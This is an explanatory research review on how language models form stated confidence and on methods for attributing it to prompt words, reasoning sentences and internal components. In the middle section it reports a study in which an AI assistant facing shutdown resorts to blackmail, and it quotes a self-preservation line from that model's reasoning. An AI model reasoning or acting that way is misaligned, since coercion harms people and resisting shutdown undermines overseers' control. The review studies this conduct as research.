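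They measured the gap between the model's scores for high numbers (70 to 99) and low ones (0 to 30). They then estimated how much each connection between components contributed to this gap, using a faster approximation to activation patching. Of Qwen's 527,743 possible connections, about 3,000 were enough to reproduce at least 70% of the effect. Removing the top 3,000 eliminated 74% to 79% of the gap in the two models. The components that mattered were mostly in the middle and late layers and varied little between datasets. Eight of Qwen's top ten on one set of questions were also in the top ten on the other two.

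After further substitutions, the researchers concluded that these components respond to the answer in the prompt largely regardless of whether it is correct. But they traced the components only in cases where the correct answer lowered confidence, so the finding may not extend to cases where it raised confidence. The cases they traced resemble Kim and Kang's finding that models were slightly more confident in their own wrong answers than in correct ones. Familiarity could explain both results, since a model's own answer is by definition one it is inclined to write.

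Weakening the top ten components improved calibration. On one dataset, Qwen's calibration error fell from 0.49 to 0.11 and Llama's from 0.57 to 0.02. But confidence can be well calibrated without being informative. A model that is right 20% of the time and always states 20% confidence would have a calibration error of zero and a Brier score of 0.16. At its lowest calibration error, Llama had a Brier score of 0.161. A milder intervention left Llama with a larger calibration error, 0.06, but a better Brier score, 0.146, so the stronger intervention may have removed useful information along with the overconfidence.

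### Do answers and uncertainty come from the same place?

Teplica, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SCIURus*, found that they largely do, but measured uncertainty with a probe, a simple classifier, rather than by asking models to state their confidence. They sampled 32 answers to each question from each of eight models, and trained the probe to predict the share of correct answers from the model's last-layer activations.

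They then blanked out the subject of a question and restored one activation at a time. If a restoration brought the model halfway back to its original probability of answering correctly, it usually brought the probe about halfway back to its original estimate. In most cases, the probe's recovery explained over 60% of the variation in the model's. When they switched off one component at a time, the match was weaker, with a median of 33%, but still better than chance in 36 of 38 combinations of model and dataset. Some overlap is expected, because the probe uses the same final activations that the model uses to write its answer.

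*Wired for Overconfidence* found that the components for stated confidence were more concentrated in middle and late layers than those for retrieving facts. Both results could hold if a model has information about its uncertainty where it produces the answer, and later components turn this information into a number and inflate it. Nobody has traced both steps in the same model with the same method.

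Teplica and colleagues also found a limit of tracing. In a question about Google Street View, restoring any one token of the name had little effect without the others. If information takes several paths at once, a method that restores one token at a time can miss all of them.

### Confidence and the decision to answer

If stated confidence isn't mainly an estimate of correctness, it may reflect how ready the model is to stand by its answer. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, studied when models decline to answer. Their experiment had four phases:

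1. Models answered 1,000 multiple-choice questions with no option to abstain. The researchers recorded the token probability of each answer, adjusted to improve calibration, and asked separately for a stated confidence.
2. The same questions came with an extra option to abstain. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of them. Its behaviour fitted a soft threshold, with an even chance of abstaining at an adjusted token probability of about 77%.
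3. The researchers steered Gemma 3 27B toward high or low confidence. Its abstention rate ranged from 66.5% with the strongest low-confidence steering to 7.0% with the strongest high-confidence steering.
4. Models received an explicit threshold and an instruction to abstain below it. GPT-4o was more cautious than instructed: at a confidence of 80%, it abstained half the time even when the threshold was only about 46%.

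The fourth phase also shows that an instruction's wording can greatly change how often a model abstains. With the instruction written for GPT-4o, Gemma abstained on at most 34.4% of questions, even at the highest thresholds. It abstained on more than 80% of questions at the 100% threshold with 13 of the 20 paraphrases the researchers then tried.

The third phase includes a formal mediation analysis. The cause is the strength of the steering and the outcome is whether the model abstains. One mediator is the shift in token probability from the abstention option to the best answer. The other is a change in the decision rule, meaning how likely the model is to abstain at a given level of confidence. The analysis splits the total effect $c$ into a direct effect $c'$ and two indirect ones:

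$$c = c' + a_1b_1 + a_2b_2$$

Each $a$ is the effect of steering on a mediator, and each $b$ is the effect of that mediator on the log-odds of abstaining. The estimates were:

| Route | Effect on the log-odds of abstaining | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in token probability | −0.55 | 67.1% |
| Change in the decision rule | −0.22 | 26.2% |
| Direct effect | −0.32 | 39% |
| Total effect | −0.82 | |

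The paper gives the first two shares and their sum, 93.3%. Adding the third, derived from the same calculation, brings the total to about 132%. The researchers explain that effects on log-odds do not add up exactly, so the shares indicate an order of importance rather than parts of a whole.

Even the order should be read with some care. Gemma always chose its most probable option, so it abstained whenever the abstention option was more probable than every answer. The first mediator is the change in the margin between the abstention option and the most probable answer. It is so close to the outcome that it was bound to carry much of the effect, like the first digit of a confidence number in the earlier discussion of trivial mediators. The researchers also measured the mediators without setting them, so the split is valid only if the mediators and the outcome have no common causes. It is well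 established that steering changes abstention, but the mediation result adds less than its percentages suggest, and it concerns abstention and token probability, not stated confidence.

In Kumaran and colleagues' study, stated confidence was worse than token probability at predicting whether answers were correct. But it helped to predict abstention in all four models, even after the researchers accounted for token probability.

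*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* followed this up in eight models. Each model answered a question, stated its confidence, and was only then told it could either show the answer to a user or reply "I don't know". Stated confidence predicted this decision better than it predicted correctness, by 0.16 in AUROC on average, while token probability predicted both about equally well. In Gemma 4 31B, a probe on the newline's activation predicted the later decision with an AUROC of 0.94 and correctness with only 0.66, although the prompt had not yet mentioned abstaining. At the end of the question, before the answer, the AUROC for the decision was 0.68, so most of this information appears once the model has answered.

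Part of stated confidence seems to reflect the model's readiness to commit and to be unrelated to correctness. The part that token probability could not account for still predicted the model's next decision (a median AUROC of 0.64) but not correctness (0.49). This partly answers the objection that a model's activations are bound to predict its own next decision better than a fact about the world. It also affects how to interpret the newline experiments, because steering and swapping showed that the newline holds information that the model turns into stated confidence, but not that this information is an estimate of correctness.

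### Self-evaluation or surface cues?

Some evidence suggests that stated confidence depends mostly on which model is answering. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six frontier models on a narrow task about writers' ages. Average confidence ranged from 62 to 88 across models, but within each model it had little to do with whether the answer was right. The correlation was 0.12 for Claude Fable 5 and negative for Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.5 and GPT-4o, which were more confident when wrong. A fixed difference between models can't explain how Gemma's newline predicted which wrong answers the model would reject, but a model can reject some errors without having a general ability to recognize them.

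Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, trained ten open models to predict their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions before answering. Before training, the models' stated confidence had a correlation of 0.04 with their accuracy. After training, the correlation was 0.73, but the researchers took this confidence from a probe instead of the model's text, so the two figures are not fully comparable.

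They then asked what the trained confidence tracks. A model's accuracy on a question is the probability it gives to the correct option. Its consistency is high when it concentrates its probability on one option, right or wrong. With $M$ options and probabilities $p_i$,

$$\text{consistency} = 1 - \frac{-\sum_i p_i \log p_i}{\log M}$$

Suppose a model gives 91% to one of four options and 3% to each of the others. Its consistency is 0.71. Its accuracy is 0.91 if the favoured option is correct and 0.03 if it is not. A confidence that tracks consistency would be the same in both cases.

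On medical questions about topics absent from the training data, one model's confidence had a correlation of 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. The model was highly confident on many questions where it reliably chose the same wrong option. On arithmetic, where the test questions closely resembled the training questions, confidence correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84). When models trained on arithmetic were tested on science or medicine, their confidence again tracked consistency. Yax and colleagues conclude that the models learned how well they do on familiar kinds of question and otherwise relied on how consistent their answers were.

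This is a kind of self-evaluation, because consistency is a property of the model and not of the prompt's wording. It would also explain why models catch some mistakes and not others. An answer that the model only narrowly favored looks doubtful when the model checks it, while a wrong answer that it gives consistently looks the same as knowledge. The experiment tested trained probes, and we don't yet know whether stated confidence works the same way. If it does, a word that makes a model give the same wrong answer more consistently should also raise its stated confidence, even if the word contains no claim of expertise. No study has tested this prediction.

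## What changes when the model reasons before it states its confidence?

When a model reasons before it answers, a word in the prompt can affect its stated confidence through the reasoning it writes first. The word "seasoned" might make the model slightly more likely to start with the Amazon, then to mention a disputed measurement, and finally to write 80 instead of 95. In *Thought Anchors* (2025), Bogdan, Macar and colleagues analysed reasoning texts that averaged 144 sentences, or about 4,200 tokens. With so many randomly sampled tokens, two runs of the same prompt can differ greatly before the model states its confidence.

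This makes the word's effect harder to detect. If $Y$ is the stated confidence and $R$ the reasoning text, the variance of $Y$ has two parts:

$$\operatorname{Var}(Y) = \mathbb{E}[\operatorname{Var}(Y \mid R)] + \operatorname{Var}(\mathbb{E}[Y \mid R])$$

When the model reasons first, its stated confidence varies both between reasoning texts and when the model states the number repeatedly after the same text. Suppose the standard deviations are 20 points between texts and 15 points after the same text (invented numbers). The total standard deviation is then $\sqrt{15^2 + 20^2} = 25$ points, and detecting an effect of 4 points takes 613 runs per prompt, compared with 221 if there were no variation between texts. At 4,200 tokens a run, testing one word takes over 5 million tokens across the two prompts. Reading the probabilities of the number after each text removes only the variation after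 the same text, so the test still needs 392 runs per prompt.

Most research on reasoning text has measured answers or decisions, so its findings apply to stated confidence only by analogy. Only two of the studies below measured stated confidence. The first, a study of phrases, used it as a check. *Reasoning Shift* (2026), which is mainly about how added context shortens a model's reasoning, also tested it.

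### Phrases that go with high or low confidence

*Uncovering Superficial Cues That Affect Confidence in LLM Reasoning* tested seven open models with 4 to 72 billion parameters on 21,500 multiple-choice questions from five datasets, covering mathematics, science, reading comprehension and everyday situations. After each reasoning text, the researchers added "So, the answer is" and read the probability of each option. They used the token probability of the chosen option as the measure of confidence.

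They then counted the phrases of one to five words in each text and used the counts to predict confidence. With $D$ texts, confidence $y_i$ and phrase counts $\mathbf{f}_i$ (scaled for the length of the text), they chose the weights $\boldsymbol\beta$ that minimize

$$\frac{1}{2D}\sum_{i=1}^{D}\bigl(y_i - \mathbf{f}_i^{\top}\boldsymbol\beta\bigr)^2 + \lambda\sum_j|\beta_j|$$

This is Lasso regression. The last term penalizes large weights, which pushes the weights of unhelpful phrases to zero.

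For a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, "looking", "option" and "options hmm" were associated with higher confidence, while "consider", "perhaps" and "really stuck" were associated with lower confidence. Oddly, "perhaps" had a negative weight by itself but a positive one in "option perhaps answer", and typical human signs of doubt, such as "um" and "I am unsure", were not among the strongest phrases.

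"Pythagorean theorem" and "km upstream" also had large negative weights. These phrases probably mark questions that are hard for the model, such as problems about geometry or boats on rivers, rather than lowering its confidence themselves. Other weights are based on almost no data. For example, "scored points total" had one of the most negative weights but occurred only twice.

To test for causation, the researchers took the five phrases with the largest positive weights and had each model answer again, once with an instruction to avoid them (suppression) and once with an instruction to use them (injection). If the phrases raise confidence, suppression should lower it and injection should raise it. The paper reports calibration error and accuracy. For a model that is overconfident at every level, adding the two gives its average confidence, which the last three columns show in percent:

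| Model | Error, original | Error, suppression | Error, injection | Confidence, original | Confidence, suppression | Confidence, injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 Qwen | 0.334 | 0.318 | 0.312 | 96 | 95 | 93 |
| R1 Qwen3 | 0.198 | 0.166 | 0.167 | 96 | 99 | 98 |
| Nemotron | 0.415 | 0.334 | 0.409 | 93 | 89 | 91 |
| Phi-4 | 0.199 | 0.194 | 0.209 | 99 | 93 | 92 |
| GPT-oss | 0.191 | 0.191 | 0.197 | 97 | 99 | 99 |
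| Qwen2.5 | 0.329 | 0.205 | 0.245 | 60 | 71 | 54 |
| Phi-4 mini | 0.285 | 0.128 | 0.132 | 95 | 78 | 38 |

Suppression reduced calibration error in six of the seven models, and the researchers conclude that the phrases affect confidence. But average confidence seems to have fallen in only four models. Qwen2.5's calibration improved because its accuracy rose from 27% to 50%, and its confidence apparently rose too.

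The injection results are a bigger problem for the conclusion. Calibration error rose in only two models, and average confidence seems to have fallen in five, although the paper states that injection made the models more overconfident. In Phi-4 mini, injection cut accuracy from 66% to 24.5%, which is about chance. Calibration error can't be smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy, so the model's average confidence was at most 38%, even though the instruction was meant to raise it.

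Besides changing phrases, the suppression instruction told the model that it tends to be overconfident. When the researchers left that statement out, the three models that had improved most lost much of their improvement. Nemotron's calibration error fell from 0.415 to 0.334 with the statement, but only to 0.404 without it.

As a further control, the researchers banned random phrases, which made calibration worse in all seven models. This control is hard to interpret because it also made the answers much worse. Phi-4's accuracy fell by 47 points with almost no change in calibration error. Its average confidence must therefore have dropped to about 53%, far lower than when the researchers banned the phrases that were supposed to matter.

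The cleanest test used no instruction. Instead, the researchers lowered the model's scores for the tokens in the chosen phrases as it wrote. A mild penalty reduced calibration error in several of five models and mostly preserved accuracy, while a complete ban did not reliably help and sometimes made accuracy much worse. So the wording of the reasoning probably has some effect on confidence, but the evidence that these particular phrases raise it is weak. The effect may also depend on the type of model. In Llama 3.3, which the researchers report separately as a failure, suppressing the phrases raised calibration error from 0.121 to 0.146 and cut accuracy by 10 points.

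To check stated confidence, the researchers had the models rate each option from 1 to 10 after the same reasoning and took the highest rating. The phrase weights from these ratings correlated with the original weights at 0.68 for two-word phrases and 0.34 for five-word phrases, so phrases that go with a high token probability also tend to go with a high stated confidence. However, the suppression and injection effects in the table are effects on token probability.

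### Sampling again from a chosen point

Regression compares texts about different questions. Resampling avoids this by keeping the question and the reasoning up to some point, and having the model write the rest again many times. Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, did this at every token of a text. Their Forking Paths Analysis has four steps:

1. Let the model write one complete reply, the base path, and record the probabilities of the likely alternatives at each token.
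2. At each position $t$, put in each likely token $w$ (including the original one) and sample a batch of continuations.
3. Extract the final answer from every continuation.
4. Calculate the distribution of answers at each position and look for sudden changes.

If $o_{t,w}$ is the distribution of answers after token $w$, the distribution at position $t$ is the average over the tokens the model might have written there:

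$$o_t = \sum_w p(x_t = w \mid x_{<t})\, o_{t,w}$$

On one question, GPT-3.5's most likely answer was Robin Tunney, which is correct, until the 34th token of its reasoning. From there, nearly all continuations ended with Mia Sara. The researchers found such forking tokens in many texts, and some were as trivial as punctuation marks. One could study confidence the same way by recording the model's stated confidence instead of its answer. A forking token would then be one after which the distribution of stated confidence suddenly shifts.

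A fork can also determine whether a later intervention works. In *Are language models aware of the road not taken?*, Zur, Geiger and colleagues (2025) gave a small Llama model a problem about the profit on a book. Once the model had written "loss", its likely answer changed from a 3% profit (correct) to a 3% loss. The researchers could often steer the model to the correct answer by altering its activations before that token, but almost never after it.

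However, many apparent forks are noise. If half of the continuations give a certain answer, an estimate of that share from 20 samples has a standard error of 11 percentage points, so two neighbouring tokens can easily differ by 15 points with no real change. In *Forking Fast*, Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026) took up to 1,000 samples per token and found that the curves became smooth except at a few forking points. The noise shrank in proportion to $1/\sqrt{S}$, where $S$ is the number of samples, as expected from random sampling alone. Most tokens in the reasoning therefore have little effect of their own.

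The method requires a lot of compute. Analysing 100 questions with two models took 1.77 billion tokens, or roughly 9 million per reasoning text. The researchers reduced the number of samples needed by pooling samples from neighbouring tokens between forks. With one setting, this made 5 samples per token about as informative as 25, and 30 about as informative as 100. However, the pooled estimates were slightly worse than the raw ones at the largest forks, which are often the ones of interest.

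Resampling by sentence takes less computation. Bogdan and colleagues chose 10 mathematics problems that a 14-billion-parameter model solved 25% to 75% of the time, and analysed one correct and one incorrect reasoning text for each. They measured each sentence's importance in two ways, both with 100 samples.

For forced-answer importance, they stopped the model before and after the sentence and made it answer at once. For counterfactual importance, they let it finish its reasoning, and compared runs that contained the sentence $S_i$ with runs that had a sentence $T_i$ of different meaning in its place:

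$$\text{importance}(S_i) = D_{\text{KL}}\bigl[\,p(A' \mid T_i \not\approx S_i)\,\|\,p(A)\,\bigr]$$

Here $A$ and $A'$ are the final answers with and without the sentence, and $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how much two distributions differ and is zero if they are the same.

Calculations scored highest when the model was forced to answer immediately, because it can't give a result it hasn't worked out yet. Plans and expressions of doubt scored highest when the model could finish reasoning, because they influence which calculations it does. The choice of measure would also matter for confidence. For example, "Let me check this against another source" may not change the stated confidence if we ask for it immediately, but may raise it by 10 points if the model goes on to check and finds agreement.

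Counterfactual importance is a total effect. To get closer to direct effects, the researchers also blocked later tokens from drawing on a sentence and measured how much those tokens' probabilities changed. The resulting effects between pairs of sentences had an average rank correlation of only 0.20 with the effects measured by resampling, or 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart.

### The model's own sentences and other people's

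Instead of resampling, a researcher could insert "But I'm not sure" into the reasoning and see whether the stated confidence falls. This text is off-policy because the model did not produce it at that point. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) tested whether such edits have the same effect as on-policy text, which the model writes itself.

The researchers used a scenario in which an AI assistant at a fictional company learns that an executive is about to shut it down and is having an affair. Some models respond with blackmail. The researchers inserted sentences expressing second thoughts, such as doubt or ethical concern. The off-policy sentences were handwritten or came from another model or a different text by the same model. To get on-policy sentences, they sampled many next sentences from the model and kept those with the intended meaning.

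The off-policy sentences mostly had little effect on the rate of blackmail, while some types of on-policy sentence reduced it by up to 100%. The contrast was smaller in the text right around each insertion, where the model continued as if the sentence had not been inserted after 25% to 28% of off-policy sentences and 11% of on-policy ones. A similar whistleblowing scenario showed the same pattern.

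The local results were reversed on mathematical problems, where the model ignored 32% of on-policy sentences but only 9% of handwritten ones. The researchers suggest that a correction to a calculation depends less on its context than a change of strategy does. It is therefore hard to guess how a handwritten doubt about the length of the Nile would affect stated confidence. Even if it had no effect, a doubt that the model generated itself might.

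Deleting a sentence raises a different problem, because the model may write the same thing later. If we remove "Sources disagree about the Amazon" and the model repeats it two sentences later, the confidence may not change, and the remark will look unimportant. Macar and colleagues define an idea's resilience as the number of times they have to remove it before the model stops restating it. They also calculate a stricter version of counterfactual importance, using only runs in which the model never restates the idea.

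All types of sentence in the blackmail scenario seemed about equally important under the ordinary measure, but plans stood out as more important under the stricter one. Statements about self-preservation, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", stopped reappearing after one to four removals and had almost no effect on the decision. A sentence like "I am quite confident about this" could similarly have little effect on the confidence number that follows it, but nobody has tested this.

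### From the prompt through the reasoning

These experiments begin with the reasoning text. One can learn how a word in the *prompt* affects stated confidence through that text by repeating the earlier pasting experiment with the reasoning, instead of the answer, as the mediator.

Macar and colleagues gave a 14-billion-parameter model multiple-choice questions, with or without a hint such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)", where B was wrong. On 40 questions, the hint made the model at least 10 percentage points more likely to choose the hinted answer. For each, they picked one reasoning text that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They pasted its first sentence after the hint-free prompt and sampled 100 continuations, then did the same with the first two sentences, and so on.

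The model gave the hinted answer more often as the researchers pasted in more of the text. The increase was usually gradual, with no single sentence responsible for most of it. The model also seemed to reconsider less when the hint was present, since the token "Wait" appeared 30% less often. The researchers call this nudged reasoning, in which the hint slightly biases many small choices.

The size of the increase is little evidence of the hint's effect, because all the selected texts ended in the hinted answer. Pasting in most of a text that reached B without a hint would also lead the model to B, and the increase might be just as gradual. Pasting a random sample of hinted texts would give the natural indirect effect, and comparing hinted texts with unhinted ones that reached B would show whether the gradual increase occurs only with hints. For stated confidence, one would similarly paste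 a random sample of reasoning from the "seasoned" prompt under the "trainee" prompt and ask for the number.

If the effect of a prompt word is equally diffuse, a search for the one sentence that carries it will fail. Macar and colleagues studied groups of sentences instead, using a model that decided whether to interview a job candidate whose name suggested either a Black woman or a White man. They grouped similar sentences from thousands of reasoning texts and used the groups as mediators in a regression. On average, the groups accounted for 77.5% of the name's effect, and the result was significant for five of eight résumés. But as in the abstention study, the researchers only observed the mediators and did not set them, so the share is uncertain.

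*Reasoning Shift* provides evidence on the other route, in which the prompt affects stated confidence directly. The researchers took partial solutions that a model had written with and without additional context in the prompt, and cut off the last 64 tokens. They asked the model for its confidence in the same partial solution under both kinds of prompt. On average, it stated lower confidence without the additional context, regardless of which prompt had produced the reasoning. The rest of the prompt can therefore change stated confidence even when the reasoning is fixed, and testing only the reasoning would miss this part of a word's effect.

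### Edits that change the dependence they measure

If a model ignores a change to a step in its reasoning, it may never have used that step, or it may have stopped using it because it looked wrong. *Schrödinger's CoT* (Kang, Musker and colleagues, 2026) studies this with GPT-OSS-20B and sums of two three-digit numbers. The model's reasoning adds one digit at a time, for example "111 + 400 = 511, 511 + 30 = 541, 541 + 5 = 546". If the researchers change the second 511 to 611, a model that relies on the text should continue with 641.

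On average, the model followed such changes 39.3% of the time. Even when it only had to copy the final sum, it wrote the original sum rather than the edited one about half the time. When the researchers let the model continue freely after an edit, it explicitly corrected the error in 44 of the 60 texts they read, so it had evidently detected that something was wrong. Its failure to follow many of the changes therefore may not mean that much of the written reasoning has no effect on its answer.

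They therefore tested whether the edit changes which earlier tokens the model draws on. They recorded the attention pattern, which determines this, in 20 unedited sums and imposed it on the edited ones. For the second addition, the share of replies that followed the edit was:

| Attention pattern | Replies that followed the edit |
|---|---|
| Free to respond to the edit | 21.1% |
| Copied from other edited sums | 14.7% |
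| Copied from unedited sums | 73.3% |

The second row shows that imposing a pattern does not by itself make the model follow an edit. Kang and colleagues conclude that the model normally relies on the step much more than a simple edit suggests, and that the edit itself reduces this reliance. The 73.3% figure doesn't measure the true dependence either, because imposing an attention pattern is also an intervention. The task is also very easy, and the model can often find the sum without the written steps. If stated confidence works similarly, replacing "all sources agree" with "all sources disagree" could make the model discount that sentence and use what it learned about rivers in training. Its stated confidence would then barely change, even if the model had relied on the original sentence.

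Even when a model's reasoning is more structured, its decision does not always follow from it. In *Breaking the Chain* (2026), Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues had 12 models write an intermediate structure, such as a marking scheme with true or false for each item, and then a decision that follows from it by a fixed rule. They edited the structure and checked whether the decision changed to match. On three of four tasks, the decision matched the original structure but not the edited one in around 20% of cases.

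That gap exaggerates the effect of editing, because passing two tests is always at least as hard as passing one. Averaging the results of the 12 models separately before and after the edit gives a more mixed picture:

| Task | Decision matches the original structure | Decision matches the edited structure |
|---|---|---|
| Grading chemistry answers | 63% | 58% |
| Checking claims | 70% | 55% |
| Predicting a program's output | 46% | 30% |
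| Checking statements against a table | 29% | 48% |

Part of the failure also comes from bad arithmetic. When the models could pass the structure to a tool that applied the rule, most of the gaps almost disappeared. On the programming task, though, the larger Qwen models predicted outputs well but were especially bad at following edited steps, probably because they worked out the result directly from the program. Somov and colleagues conclude that intermediate structures act as influential context rather than as stable mediators.

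Usually no rule determines which stated confidence should follow from a given reasoning text, so a researcher can't tell whether a change from 95 to 90 is too small. The researcher could avoid this problem by putting a rule in the prompt, such as "start at 95 and subtract 10 for each doubt you list". If the model lists one doubt and the researcher adds a second, the number should fall from 85 to 75. If the model still writes 85, it has not followed the edited list, although it might have followed its original one.

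## Why can a score for a single token mislead?

The score from a word-by-word test is correct for one edit of one prompt. It misleads when someone takes it to mean more, for example that a word with a score of zero is unimportant, or that a score measures the effect of the word's meaning.

### Words that act together

Suppose the prompt begins "You are a seasoned, renowned geographer", and the average stated confidence is 90 with both adjectives and 60 with neither. Together they have an effect of 30 points. How much of that should "seasoned" get? It depends on what happens when only one of the two is present. Here are three possibilities, with invented numbers:

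| | Either word is enough | Both words are needed | Each word adds 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence with neither word | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Confidence with one word | 90 | 60 | 75 |
| Confidence with both words | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Effect of deleting one word | 0 | 30 | 15 |
| Sum of the two single-word effects | 0 | 60 | 30 |
| Effect of deleting both words | 30 | 30 | 30 |

If either word is enough to produce the effect, deleting one changes nothing because the other still produces it. Both score zero, and someone who trusted those scores might remove both words and see confidence fall by 30 points. If both words are needed, deleting either one removes the whole 30-point effect, so the two scores add up to 60, twice the real effect. Single-word scores are safe to add up only in the last column.

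The Shapley value, a formula from game theory for sharing a team's winnings among its members, avoids both errors. One adds the words to the prompt one at a time, in every possible order, and credits each word with the average change in confidence when it joins. Let $N$ be the set of $n$ words and $v(S)$ the average confidence when only the words in $S$ are present. The score of word $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

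With two words, "seasoned" comes first in one order and second in the other. If either word alone is enough, "seasoned" adds 30 points when it comes first and nothing when it comes second, so its score is $(30+0)/2 = 15$. If both words are needed, it adds nothing when it comes first and 30 points when it comes second, so its score is again 15. "Renowned" gets the same score in both cases, and the two scores correctly add up to 30.

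But the Shapley value is also 15 when each word simply adds 15, so it hides the difference between the three cases. That difference matters to anyone who wants to fix the prompt. Deleting "seasoned" would do nothing in the first case, remove the whole effect in the second and remove half of it in the third. To tell the cases apart, one can calculate the interaction:

$$I = v(\text{both}) - v(\text{seasoned only}) - v(\text{renowned only}) + v(\text{neither})$$

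The interaction is −30 if either word is enough, +30 if both are needed and 0 if each adds 15. Because it combines four averages instead of two, detecting an interaction of a given size takes twice as many runs per prompt. With the standard deviation of 15 points assumed earlier, detecting an interaction of 4 points takes about 441 runs of each prompt, and a 40-word prompt has 780 pairs of words.

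Exact Shapley values require far more prompts, one for every combination of words, which is about 1.1 trillion for a 40-word prompt. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* tests a local version that needs far fewer. With the larger models, it removes each unit of text together with every combination of its two immediate neighbours, which takes at most seven edited prompts per unit. This would detect an overlap between the adjacent words "seasoned" and "renowned", but would miss one between "seasoned" at the start of a prompt and "draw on your long experience" at the end.

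### Deleting more than one word at a time

That paper's method, MExGen, works like the hierarchical search described earlier. It scores large units first, here whole sentences, and splits only the highest-scoring ones into phrases or words. Deleting the whole phrase "seasoned, renowned" shows an effect of 30 points in all three cases. But if two sentences have the same meaning, deleting either one at the first stage may change nothing, and MExGen will split neither.

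The researchers tested MExGen on news summaries and on questions about a passage. They deleted up to 20% of each text, starting with the highest-scoring units, and measured how much the output changed. MExGen beat an existing Shapley tool in seven of eight combinations of model and dataset. Deleting one unit at a time worked 90% to 100% as well as the best MExGen variant that deletes several together. Joint effects may therefore have been rare in these tasks, perhaps because a passage usually gives the answer to a question only once. Two compliments in a row seem more likely to have overlapping effects.

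In the same study, the researchers also asked the model which parts of the text had mattered most. Granite 3.3, a model with 8 billion parameters, did about half as well as the deletion methods when they scored the results by token probability. The much larger DeepSeek-V3 matched single deletions on one of two datasets. Asking takes one query, but it can't yet replace testing.

Another approach is to delete many words at random and work out afterwards which ones mattered. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, describe the standard version. Each word has a 50% chance of staying in the text. After a number of such random deletions, one fits the model

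$$\hat f(v) = \sum_i w_i v_i$$

where $v_i$ is 1 if word $i$ stayed and 0 if it did not, and the weight $w_i$ is the word's score. In their tests, the outcome was the probability of the model's original reply, and they used between 32 and 256 random deletions per text.

Random deletions could save many calls when the outcome is stated confidence. In a word-by-word test, a run without "seasoned" helps to measure only the effect of that word. With random deletions, every run counts towards the score of every word, because about half of the runs contain the word and half do not. The earlier example needed 466 runs of each of 41 prompts, or about 19,100 calls. With random deletions, about 930 calls would give each word roughly 466 runs with it and 466 without it, which would be enough if the noise stays the same. However, the score would be a word's average effect in prompts that have lost about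 half of their other words. Such prompts may be gibberish, and the researcher would at least have to protect the words that ask for a confidence number.

The fitted model also assumes that effects add up. If either adjective is enough, the true values are 60 with neither word and 90 with one or both. The best fit (with a constant added) gives each word 15 points and predicts 67.5 with neither, 82.5 with one and 97.5 with both, so every prediction is off by 7.5 points. Comparing predictions with the results of new deletions would expose the problem. Cohen-Wang and colleagues make this comparison, but they use a rank correlation, which would still be fairly high in this example, at 0.82.

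Cohen-Wang and colleagues avoid repeating the deletions for each new text by using the model's attention heads, some of which indicate a token's influence much better than others. They learned one weight per head from 2,000 texts with 32 random deletions each, which took the equivalent of about 64,000 passes through the model. Scoring a new text then takes less than half the time of a single pass, and the scores were about as accurate as those from many deletions on that text. Even counting the training, the method takes less compute than 32 deletions per text after about 2,000 texts. Averaging all the heads equally worked badly for one of the models. The method needs access to the model's attention weights, and its scores still assume that the effects of tokens add up.

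### Searching for the smallest set of edits

One can also drop the idea of a score per word and ask which words would have to go for the output to change. Goethals, Provost and Sedoc (2026), in *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior*, search for the smallest sets of words that have this effect. Because replies vary, they define a change as moving an average over several runs across a threshold. Their algorithm works as follows:

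1. Run the original prompt several times and check that the average is above the threshold.
2. Replace each word in turn with underscores and run the prompt again. Any word that brings the average below the threshold is an explanation by itself.
3. Try combinations of the remaining words, smallest first, and stop after finding five explanations or when the time runs out.

Suppose the threshold is a stated confidence of 80. If either adjective is enough, masking one leaves the average at 90, and the search returns the pair "seasoned" and "renowned". If both are needed, masking one lowers the average to 60, and the search returns two explanations of one word each. The search therefore distinguishes two cases that have the same Shapley values. But its result depends on the threshold. If each word adds 15 points, the search returns two single-word explanations at a threshold of 80 and the pair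 at a threshold of 70.

In one experiment by Goethals and colleagues, who did not study stated confidence, two small open models wrote news articles from headlines, and a classifier judged whether each article leaned to the right. The explanations contained 1.12 words on average for LLaMA and 1.04 for OLMo. These averages don't show that words rarely act together, because the algorithm tries single words first and stops at five explanations. For OLMo it found 4.77 per headline on average, so it usually stopped before it had tested many pairs.

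Some of those explanations may also be due to chance, because the researchers ran each prompt only ten times and didn't test for significance. Suppose a headline leads to a right-leaning article 60% of the time, no matter which word they mask. Ten runs will still give fewer than five such articles about 17% of the time, so a ten-word headline would produce one or two false explanations on average. More runs per prompt would fix this, but the number of prompts rises quickly when masking larger combinations of words, since 40 words make 780 pairs and 9,880 triples.

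The search finds nothing if the model behaves the same way whatever the prompt contains, for example if it always writes 95. Goethals and colleagues point out that finding nothing suggests the cause lies in the model and not in the wording.

### Calculating sensitivity instead of editing

With access to a model's internals, researchers can calculate how strongly its output responds to a tiny change in each token, without editing the text at all. A word can't change by a tiny amount, but the numbers in its embedding can. Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026), in *Jacobian Scopes*, define the influence of token $t$ as

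$$\text{influence}_t = \left\lVert \mathbf{v}^{\top}\,\frac{\partial \mathbf{y}}{\partial \mathbf{x}_t} \right\rVert_2$$

Here $\mathbf{x}_t$ is the token's embedding, $\mathbf{y}$ is the final activation, from which the model computes its scores for the next token, and $\mathbf{v}$ selects the aspect of the output to explain. One backward pass through the model gives the influence of every token in the prompt. In one example this took 0.027 seconds, while an ordinary pass took 0.069 seconds.

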